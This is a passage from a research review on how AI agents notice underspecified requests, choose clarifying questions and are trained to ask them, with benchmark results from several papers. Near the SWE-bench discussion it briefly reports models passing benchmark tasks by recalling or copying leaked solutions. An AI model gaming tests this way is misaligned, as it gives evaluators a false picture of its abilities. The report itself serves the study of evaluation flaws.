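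The model then picks one of the questions that remain, and after each reply decides whether to ask another. In the file task, "Does age count from creation or from last opening?" would remain, because the two sets of programs treat the budget template differently. A single faulty program couldn't create this difference, because the other two in its set would outvote it.

CONTRA makes up its own test inputs, so it might keep a question about whether the cutoff is one year or ten even if the manager's drive has no files between those ages. That is sensible for a program that will later run on other drives. For a single clean-up, the agent should test the question on the drive's actual files.

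Fang and colleagues tried the method on 419 underspecified programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions per task. Precision is the share of a method's questions that match the benchmark's list of necessary questions, and recall is the share of that list that the method asks. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. These are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

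| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that lets the model ask or write code | 41.6% | 19.3% | 25.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% | 41.2% |

Even CONTRA missed 62% of the necessary questions. More than half of the questions it asked weren't on the list, although some of those may have been reasonable. Running the programs discards some necessary questions along with the unnecessary ones. Without that step, precision with GPT-5-mini fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but recall rose from 34.6% to 38.9%. Better questions led to only slightly better programs. With GPT-5.5, 64.6% of the final programs passed the tests, compared with 62.5% for the simple prompt.

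Researchers also need to test detectors on complete requests, because a detector that asks about everything would never miss a gap. *CLEAT* (2026), a paper on training agents to ask, found that methods with similar rates of asking about vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed. In a separate comparison by Fang and colleagues using the model Qwen3.8-27B, CONTRA and Claude Code each asked something on 5% of the complete tasks, while OpenHands, another coding agent, asked on 32.5%. However, Claude Code asked only 6.3% of the necessary questions, compared with 20.7% for CONTRA.

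### Asking the model for two scores

In Matsnev's own method, the agent rates how incomplete the request is before each step, without repeated sampling. The scale runs from 0 (the request specifies everything) through 0.5 (it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference) to 1 (critical details are missing). The agent separately scores its confidence in the next action. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

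Matsnev tested a method in which agents give two confidence scores, using five models in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. Half of the tasks had details removed, such as a product's colour or the object to put away. Agents in the comparison groups could also ask questions but gave only one confidence score. The two-score method had an average F1 of 0.46 in the shop and 0.68 in the household, compared with 0.21 and 0.50 for the better of the two single-score methods.

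These gains look less impressive when compared with an agent that asks on every task, which would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67 because half the tasks were incomplete. Accuracy, the share of tasks on which the agent was right to ask or not to ask, is a better guide, since always asking would score only 50%. The two-score method averaged 68% in the household, a real improvement, but 49% in the shop, no better than chance. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right on only 21% of the shop tasks. A possible explanation is that detailed requests are harder to satisfy, so the agent asked when it couldn't find an exact match, which would mean it was still mistaking difficulty for missing information.

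The same score also means different things for different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 in the household setting, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp's F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, but GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking and its F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07. A developer would have to adjust the threshold for each new model.

Scoring the request may distract an agent from the task. Across all models and tests, agents completed an average of 28.6% of tasks with a single score that they did not keep in their history and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev found that some agents wrote long arguments about whether the request was complete and then gave little thought to the next action. The overall difference in completion rates is small, though, and each agent attempted each task only once.

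### Models that recognise ambiguity but don't ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, the answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year. The models first answered the questions normally, and another model checked whether they had asked for clarification. In a separate test, each model judged whether the same questions were ambiguous. The table gives results for four of the models when they were given no background documents.

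| Model | Ambiguous questions it judged ambiguous | Clear questions it judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that the models often detect that a question is ambiguous but don't indicate this in their answers. They attribute this to training that rewards answers human raters find helpful, which teaches models not to express uncertainty.

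The second test, which measured recognition, used a prompt that called the model an expert in ambiguity, defined the term and asked for a list of interpretations if the question was ambiguous. A model may look for a second meaning only when told to, much as a person may answer a question about "the president" without thinking of earlier presidents. The experiment therefore shows that models can find ambiguity when asked to, but not that they had noticed it while answering.

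Much of GPT-4.1's 76% recognition rate may come from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous. It judged about half of the clear questions ambiguous, and about half of the questions that people had rewritten to have only one meaning. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) similarly found that coding models struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

Rewards may not be the reason models rarely ask for clarification. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working together on a task also rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption. Models could have learned this from human writing. Su and Cardie did not compare models trained with different rewards, so their explanation remains untested. The models they used are also now old.

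The right remedy depends on why models fail to point out gaps in a task. If they don't look for gaps while they work, a separate prompt that tells them to look could help. If they notice gaps but have learned not to mention them, developers need to change the training.

### A separate agent for detection

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) paired an agent that edits code with an "intent agent" that follows its progress and checks whether it lacks information that only the user has. They tested this on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs.

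The blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives two more baselines from the paper. An agent that couldn't ask questions solved 54.8% of the tasks, and one with the full instructions solved 70.4%, so the pair recovered nearly all of the loss. The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks. It solved 76.9% of the rest, and the agent that couldn't ask solved 77.6% of those same tasks, which suggests that the missing details seldom mattered there. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the pair also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them, averaging 8.7 each time compared with 3.1 for Claude.

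The advantage was much smaller when Fang and colleagues tested the same design on their programming tasks. The design's average F1 was 27.3%, only two points above the simple prompt's. Those tasks called for short programs, so the second agent had less work in progress to examine, which may explain part of the difference.

A second agent can also look for gaps after the work is done. In another test, Fang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 carry out 40 small coding tasks, then review each request and the changed code without seeing the first agent's report. Of the 262 choices identified in total, 116 appeared only in the review, 89 only in the report, and 57 in both, so each missed a large share of what the other found. On the shared drive, a reviewer with only the request and the list of files could spot the budget template marked for deletion, but it wouldn't know that the manager had told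 the first agent last week to get rid of it.

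## Choosing what to ask and when

An agent may find four gaps in the manager's instruction when she has time for only one question. It then has to pick the question that will help most and ask it while the answer can still affect the work.

### Questions that divide the readings

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose questions by how far the answer should narrow down what the user wants. If S is the task as stated and h a possible solution, the expected information gain of a question q is

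EIG(q) = H[p(h | S)] − Σ p(a | q, S) · H[p(h | S, q, a)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. H is entropy, the measure of spread from the previous section. The first term is the uncertainty now, and the second is the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer.

The manager's sentence had 36 readings. If all of them are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits. The agent could ask one of two questions:

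- "Should I count a file's age from its creation, its last change or its last opening?" Each answer leaves 12 readings, or 3.58 bits, so the gain is 1.58 bits.
- "Do you want the files erased for good?" Each answer leaves 18 readings, or 4.17 bits, so the gain is 1 bit.

By this measure, the agent should ask about the date. A yes-or-no question gains the most, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. "Do you mean three years?" separates 12 readings from 24 and gains 0.92 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that, among questions with the same number of answers, the best one divides equally likely solutions into groups of equal size. Questions with more answers can gain more. A list of all 36 readings would settle the meaning at once, but the manager would have to read it, so the researchers prefer questions with few answers and subtract a penalty for each question.

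For most tasks nobody can list every reading, so the method works from a sample:

1. The model writes a varied set of possible solutions.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, it works out what the answer would be if each solution were the right one.
4. It asks the question whose answers are most evenly spread, after allowing for cost.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tried this on programming tasks and on a ten-question version of Twenty Questions, in which the model had to guess an animal. It worked better than telling the model to ask a good question or letting it pick the best of five questions. Treating the sampled animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which favoured the wrong animals. The advantage was smaller with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger of the two main models, and current models are much stronger than that.

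### Answers that would change nothing

Information gain is calculated from entropy, so it also ignores how much the difference between readings matters. If the three dates select almost the same files on this drive, the question about dates still gains 1.58 bits, even though the manager's reply will hardly change what the agent deletes. The question about permanence gains less, but its answer could prevent a failed backup.

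The formula also assumes that the user can answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues treat "I don't know" as random noise and leave it out. It can be included by multiplying the expected gain by k, the probability that the user knows the answer, if k is the same whichever reading is right. Many people don't know that a computer keeps three dates for a file. If k is 0.4 for the question about dates, its expected gain is 0.4 × 1.58 = 0.63 bits, less than that of a question about permanence that the user can certainly answer.

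Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can tell which answers matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and some incomplete records, and an "operator" knows facts about today that the records lack. An optimisation program then calculates what each hidden fact is worth:

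regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss without the fact, loss with the fact)

The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. Regret is the loss the agent risks even with the safest plan when it doesn't know whether the fact holds. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0.

Not knowing a piece of bad news causes no regret if the news wouldn't change the best decision. In one task, the agent has to choose a recipe for blending sweets. The best possible profit today is $2,800. It would have been $3,250 at the old price of glucose syrup and $5,110 at the old price of maltose. Both price rises reduce the profit, but only the rise in maltose changes the best recipe.

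How useful a question is can also change as the agent learns more. In a task about shared rides, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each journey causes no regret if the agent has only the records, but a regret of 0.141 once it knows the other hidden facts. For an early return time for one vehicle, the regret falls from 0.353 to 0.007. An agent should therefore reconsider its list of questions after each reply.

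Tang and colleagues added facts that resemble the relevant ones but leave the best plan unchanged. For example, a 10:00 return deadline for vehicle 1 changes the plan, but a 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 does not. The table shows what information each model had gathered before submitting its first plan and how often that plan was unworkable.

| Model | Decisive facts learned | Look-alikes learned | First plan unworkable |
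|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5–28% of their first plans were unworkable, so most failures came from facts they hadn't found out. Asking more questions didn't help on the larger tasks. On 17 of these, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about eleven questions per task and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the facts that only looked decisive.

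The operator in the test answered only questions about particular objects, so an agent that asked "Is there anything else I should know?" learned nothing. A real dispatcher would probably mention the driver who has to leave early. The results are good evidence that agents choose their questions badly, but they may understate what an agent would learn from a helpful person.

### What asking recovers

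*Ambig-SWE* measured how much of the information missing from a task agents can recover by asking. GPT-4o reduced each of 500 issues (reports of faults or missing features in real software) to a summary without details such as code and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, from the summary alone, or from the summary with a simulated user who had the full report. In the last setting, the instructions required agents to ask questions, because otherwise they almost never did.

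All six models solved significantly more issues when they could ask questions, up to 74% more than with the summary alone, but none did as well as with the full report. A separate experiment gave agents either the full report or the summary and let them decide whether to ask. In this test, an agent that always asks or never asks makes the right choice half the time.

| Model | Released | Success with questions, relative to the full report | Questions per issue | Best accuracy in telling summaries from full reports |
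|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 89% | 4.0 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | June 2024 | up to 80% | 3.8 | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 2024 | up to 80% | 3.5 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2024 | 59% | 4.6 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 54% | 2.6 | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 2025 | – | 6.0 | 50% |

The accuracy figures are the best of three prompts, and the wording mattered a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 improved from 74% to 89% when told that its success depended on having all the details. With that wording, it asked about only 3% of the full reports but still failed to ask about 18% of the summaries. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did worse with the same wording than with a milder prompt, because it asked about 36% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the prompts. The summaries were also vaguer than many real incomplete reports, which often contain some code or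 an error message, so missing details may be harder to detect in practice than these figures suggest.

The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked about details of the program that a person reporting a fault often wouldn't know, so it wasted turns on questions the user couldn't answer. Qwen 3 Coder got about as much information from six questions as Claude Sonnet 4 did from four. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway. On the shared drive, an agent that worked like the Sonnet models would look up the access dates itself and ask only what the space is for.

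### Removing one detail at a time

Because *Ambig-SWE* removed most of a report at once, its results don't show which missing detail caused a failure. *LHAW* removed only one or two details from each of its long tasks. A language model first marked the removable details and estimated whether the task would fail without each one and whether an agent could guess it. The model could then remove a detail in three ways. If the instructions asked for sky-blue column headings with an exact colour code, it could delete the colour, mention only "a specific shade of blue", or ask for "an appropriate color".

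A detail that looks essential may not be, so the researchers ran agents on every altered task. They sorted the tasks into those that agents always failed, those with mixed results and those that agents completed regardless. They discarded any instruction that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, removing the age range from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a clear request for all users.

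The final 285 tasks were made only by deleting details, but in a trial with Gemini 3 Flash, replacing a detail with a vague phrase lowered performance more than deleting it. The agent completed 19% of office tasks with a vague phrase and 30% with the detail deleted, counting a task as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The researchers suggest that a phrase such as "the file" often leads an agent to make a confident wrong guess, while a deletion may be easier to notice. This qualifies the earlier point that missing details are harder to spot than unclear words.

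The agents then received a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table uses the same measure, one success in three attempts.

| Model | Tool-use tasks: attempts with a question | Success without and with the tool | Coding tasks: attempts with a question | Success without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
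| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 on the tool-use tasks while asking fewer questions. On the coding tasks it rarely asked and gained nothing, so a model's habits in one kind of work don't reliably predict its habits in another.

A short note about the user also changed how often the model asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the instructions described someone sitting beside it and waiting to help, but only 124 when they described a busy executive. With the executive, a larger share of its questions concerned tasks that agents couldn't complete without the missing detail. However, the tool raised its average score for partial progress by only 17 points, compared with 26 for the waiting user. Developers can therefore use such a note to make a model interrupt less often and more selectively, at some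 loss in results.

A language model that graded the questions most often faulted them for combining several in one, although this does reduce the number of interruptions.

### When the answer arrives

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, tested how long a missing detail stays useful, using 84 of the *LHAW* tasks. The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted the detail as a message from the user after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with complete instructions. They also ran every task with complete instructions from the start, and again with the detail never supplied. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, while DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only the tool-use tasks.

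The researchers expected a late answer to help only with work that the agent hadn't already committed itself to:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the steps so far that depend on the missing detail. In the file task, listing the drive's contents doesn't depend on whether deletion is permanent, so an answer about permanence keeps its full value until the first deletion. The starting date matters earlier, when the agent decides which files to put on its list. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo a step, but the agent can redo a list in seconds.

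The next table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A goal is what the agent must produce, an input is where it finds its data, and a constraint is a rule or limit it must follow.

| Missing detail | Tasks | Complete instructions | Detail at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Tool use | 80 | 78 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Goal | Coding | 83 | 86 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
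| Input | Tool use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Input | Coding | 83 | 100 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint | Coding | 81 | 81 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On the tool-use tasks, telling agents the goal lost most of its value early. Success was down to 50% when agents didn't learn the goal until the 30% mark. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring. On the coding tasks, all three kinds of information still helped near the end. The researchers attribute the difference to task length, since the tool-use tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and a wrong choice at the start wastes most of them.

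The advice to settle goals in the first tenth of a task therefore comes mainly from one benchmark and 18 combinations of model and task. The paper's abstract also says that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none, but most of the paper's figures contradict this. The results for constraints may not apply to the shared drive. A programmer can still correct code after learning of a rule, but telling the agent to leave the finance folder alone is useless once it has erased the folder.

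In 300 further sessions on office tasks, the same researchers told three models that information might be missing and let them ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Judging by the tool-use tasks, this is late to ask about a missing goal. But the researchers found no clear effect of when missing goals were clarified in the office tasks, where even agents with complete instructions usually failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%), despite asking less often and later.

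### The software around the model

Companies can build different agents from the same model by changing the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined five models with four harnesses and ran each combination three times on seven versions of each of 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. One version of each task was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. For example, if the complete version asked for the number of lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce.

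An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and kept to its rules. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question. To estimate what a reply would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| Version | Finished | Kept to the rules | Success | Estimated success with replies |
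|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents often failed to finish when the goal was unclear, which at least alerts the user to a problem, but when a constraint was unclear they finished as usual and broke it. Such a violation still matters to a user whose private files the agent has read, even if it is harsh to mark an agent against a rule that nobody gave it. Users' replies would have helped little with constraints because the agents seldom asked about them.

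Missing details lowered success more than ambiguous ones in all three groups, the opposite of the result for Gemini 3 Flash in *LHAW*. The two tests may differ in how much information they left in the instructions. An ambiguous instruction in AM-Bench can still suggest the right reading as one of several, while "an appropriate color" gives no hint of which colour the user wanted.

The models ranked differently depending on the information they had. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna did best on the complete tasks but came fourth and fifth on average across the other versions, succeeding in 17.0% and 13.6% of runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash led on those versions with 24.8%. The effect of the harness also depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

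Agents in NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses. Asking rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, largely because of NullClaw. A company that has tested a model in one harness therefore can't assume it will ask as often in another. The scoring put agents that asked at a disadvantage because they got no reply. NullClaw's average success was 2.3 points below the Codex harness's, but 6.4 points above it in the estimates that allow for replies.

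### Real and simulated users

Those estimates assume that the answer to one question gives the agent everything it was missing. To check how people actually reply, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the planning tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. The participants could see the hidden facts, so they could check and correct each plan.

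When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people left out the correcting fact in 43% of their replies, and instead just rejected the plan or gave a hint. A simulated user with a simple prompt left the fact out in only 7%. In the shared drive case, a reply without the fact would be "No, that list is wrong", and a reply with it would be "No, the 2019 contracts have to stay because of the audit". With the second reply, the agent can correct its plan even if it would never have thought to ask about contracts.

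With such a helpful simulated user, an agent can recover from a bad plan without asking good questions. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, 48.5% of the agent's first plans with the simulated user were unworkable, compared with 32.9% of those with people. After corrections, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. The final figures are too close to prove much, but the plans clearly improved more with the simulated user. If a test scores only the final result, the agent therefore gets credit for information that the user volunteered. Tang and colleagues recommend scoring the first plan, made before any feedback, and reporting the final one separately.

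They also used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulated user, which left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies. On 24 tasks, the agent produced 20 perfect final plans with this user and 17 with the simple one, but also one more unworkable plan, so the simple version doesn't distort every result in the same direction. The main finding held with both simulated users. The agent's first plan was unworkable on 14 or 16 of the 24 tasks when it had to ask, depending on the simulated user, and on only one or two when it had all the facts from the start.

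*Ambig-SWE*, *LHAW* and the sessions in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* all relied on simulated users who had the missing details and replied at once. Agents probably do better with answers than without them, but the size of the gain is less certain because a real user may give an incomplete answer or take an hour to reply.

Simulated users came closer to people in *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (2025), where an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo collected information from several colleagues. In 100 tasks, real people played some of those colleagues. The results were similar but slightly better with people, who wrote slightly longer replies than the simulated colleagues and asked more questions of their own. The researchers had told the people to behave as respectful colleagues, and their job was to look things up in documents. Simulated users may be adequate for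 that kind of task, but less so when the user has to explain what is wrong with a plan. Differences between simulated and real users also matter when developers train models to ask questions, because a model that practises with a generous simulated user may come to rely on corrections that people don't give.

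## Training models to ask

The agents in the last section often failed to ask questions even when someone could have answered. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in ordinary use. More than half of 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information, and the models tested, from small open ones to frontier systems, asked a follow-up question on fewer than 11% of these requests. Larger models did no better, so the cause is probably not a lack of ability. The paper attributes the problem to training that covers only a single reply and rewards direct answers.

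### Why a question scores badly

Companies teach a model what people like by asking raters to rank several possible next replies in a conversation. Suppose a rater sees the manager's request with two replies: a finished list of old files and the question "Do you count from creation or from last opening?" The list looks complete, and the rater can't tell that it uses the wrong date or what the question would have led to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters therefore prefer complete answers that presume too much.

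An automatic grader that looks for the correct answer in a single reply gives a question no points, while a guess between two equally likely readings earns half a point on average. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, avoid this by scoring the whole conversation. In their shopping game, a model has to work out which object a customer means. It gets 1 point for the right object, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.1 for each question. With two possible jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one earns 0.9. The earlier threshold for asking, 1 − q/L, is 95% here, because a question loses 0.1 points (q) and a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one (L).

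### Judging a reply by the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi changed how preferences are formed. Their data consisted of factual questions to which several annotators had given answers, and each distinct answer stood for a user with a particular reading. The method has four steps:

1. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. Simulated users reply to each clarifying question, each with a different expected answer in mind.
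3. The model answers every user.
4. Each of the seven original replies gets a score, which is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

Suppose three managers send the same request about old files. Two measure a file's age from when it was last opened, and one from when it was created. If the model uses the date last opened, it satisfies two of them, while asking can satisfy all three, so asking is the better response. If all three managers measure from the date last opened, acting and asking both satisfy everyone, and the model should go ahead without asking.

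For comparison, the researchers ranked the same clarifying questions with a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, trained on 3.8 million preferences between single replies. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. A high score means that a model gave the answers its users expected and few others.

| Model | Before preference training | Single-reply scores | Scores from the later conversation |
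|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking ahead helped all three models, while single-reply scores helped only one of them much. This shows that single-reply scores are poor at picking out useful questions. But the models in this table always asked, and training compared questions only with other questions, so the results don't test the suspicion that raters prefer answers over questions.

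Learning when to ask was harder. When Llama 2 could choose whether to ask or answer directly, it answered directly 44% of the time, and its F1 was only 24.3. Its choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, while choosing at random, with the same share of direct answers, would have matched in 52.1%.

### Tasks without anyone to ask

Many coding tasks give an agent no chance to ask questions. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, uses real problem reports from twelve open-source projects. The agent sees the report and the code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works.

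In OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers checked 1,699 of these tasks and flagged 38.3% as underspecified. The method leaned toward flagging, because three people reviewed each task and one serious objection was enough. In one task, the report said that a function ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning in exact words that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. A sensible programmer would have asked them what they wanted, but the agent could pass only by guessing the wording.

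OpenAI kept 500 tasks that passed the review. This made the benchmark a fairer test of programming, but it also removed many tasks on which an agent should ask for clarification. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 often failed, and 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some of the solutions were also in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled release notes that mentioned a parameter missing from the task description.

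OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, some because hidden tests check for requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Training agents on tasks like these rewards them for guessing or remembering details they should have asked about.

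### Rewarding what the reply adds

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. The information gain in the last section was an average over possible answers, calculated before asking. CIGAsk waits for the simulated user's reply and measures how much it helped:

reward = log p(correct answer, with the user's reply) − log p(correct answer, without it)

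The probabilities come from a reference model that stays the same throughout training. Suppose it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 without the reply and 0.8 with it. The reward is ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4, or about 1.39. The reward is 0 if the reply leaves the probability unchanged, and −1.39 if the reply lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. CIGAsk limits each reward to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3, so the three rewards become 0.42, 0 and −0.15.

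A logarithm measures ratios, so a rise from 1% to 4% also earns 1.39, although the model would still almost certainly be wrong. The method therefore scores the final answer as well.

A model that never asks gets no signal from the formula, because there is no reply to measure. The second reward deals with this by using labels that say whether each request is ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers directly |
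|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o as the simulated user. Their main data came from PACIFIC, a collection of questions about company accounts. It has 15,087 training examples and 1,952 test examples, and about 16% of them are ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question asks for an amount without saying which year. F1 here measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

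| Version | F1 | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to ask every time | 17.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that allows questions | 48.1 | 33% | 41% |
| Imitation of example conversations | 58.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 68.3 | 9% | 4% |
| The same, with the reward for what to ask | 73.6 | 17% | 4% |
| The same, with the reward for when to ask | 74.4 | 76% | 17% |
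| Full CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87% | 26% |

The fourth row is the most informative about why models don't ask. This version could ask a user questions and get answers, and its score depended on the final answer, yet it asked about only 9% of ambiguous requests. Scoring the whole conversation isn't enough if the model almost never asks at the start, because training then has few successful questions to reinforce.

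The full version still asks too many questions. Given 1,000 requests, 160 of them ambiguous, it would ask about 140 of the ambiguous requests and 218 of the clear ones, so about 61% of the requests it asked about would be clear. The problem is not inherent in the method, since CIGAsk with another model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones. Its F1 of 77.4 with that model was higher than the 72.6 reported for a rival method, but the two teams tested under different conditions, and Li and colleagues ran each version only once.

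When the model in training scored its own questions in place of the fixed reference model, F1 fell from 79.5 to 60.7 and the share of ambiguous requests it asked about fell from 87% to 23%.

CIGAsk needs a correct answer and an ambiguity label for every training example. Financial questions have both, but for the file task, a developer would first have to write down what each simulated manager wants deleted.

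### Questions that a user can answer

CLARITI, built by Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), is a small model that questions the user before a separate coding agent starts work. The researchers first studied what makes a question useful, then rewarded the model for asking questions with those qualities. Rewarding it for the agent's success instead would have meant running the agent for up to 30 steps after every set of questions.

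Removing information from 700 problem reports lowered an AI agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. A statistical analysis linked success most strongly to details of the error, such as its message, and less to a description of how the program should behave. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is only a rough guide.

They also compared questions whose answers appeared in the full report with questions whose answers did not. People can usually supply something they can see or copy. "Share the stack trace" is a good request because the user can copy the program's record of where it failed. "What is the middleware execution order?" is harder to answer because it asks how the program works internally. In the file task, "What do you need the space for?" is a question the user can usually answer.

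The reward has four equally weighted parts, which a language model judges in order:

1. Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
2. Diversity is the share that don't resemble the other questions or ones the model has asked about other reports.
3. Answerability is the share whose answers appear in the full report.
4. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information linked to success.

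A set of questions that fails one check gets no reward and doesn't reach the next. This order stops the model from earning credit by asking what the user has just said. A question that the shortened report already answers is always answerable, so it could earn credit without the first check.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 3,000 example sets of questions, then with reinforcement learning on 1,000 reports. They tested it on 250 shortened reports from other projects, with GPT-5 simulating the user.

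| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
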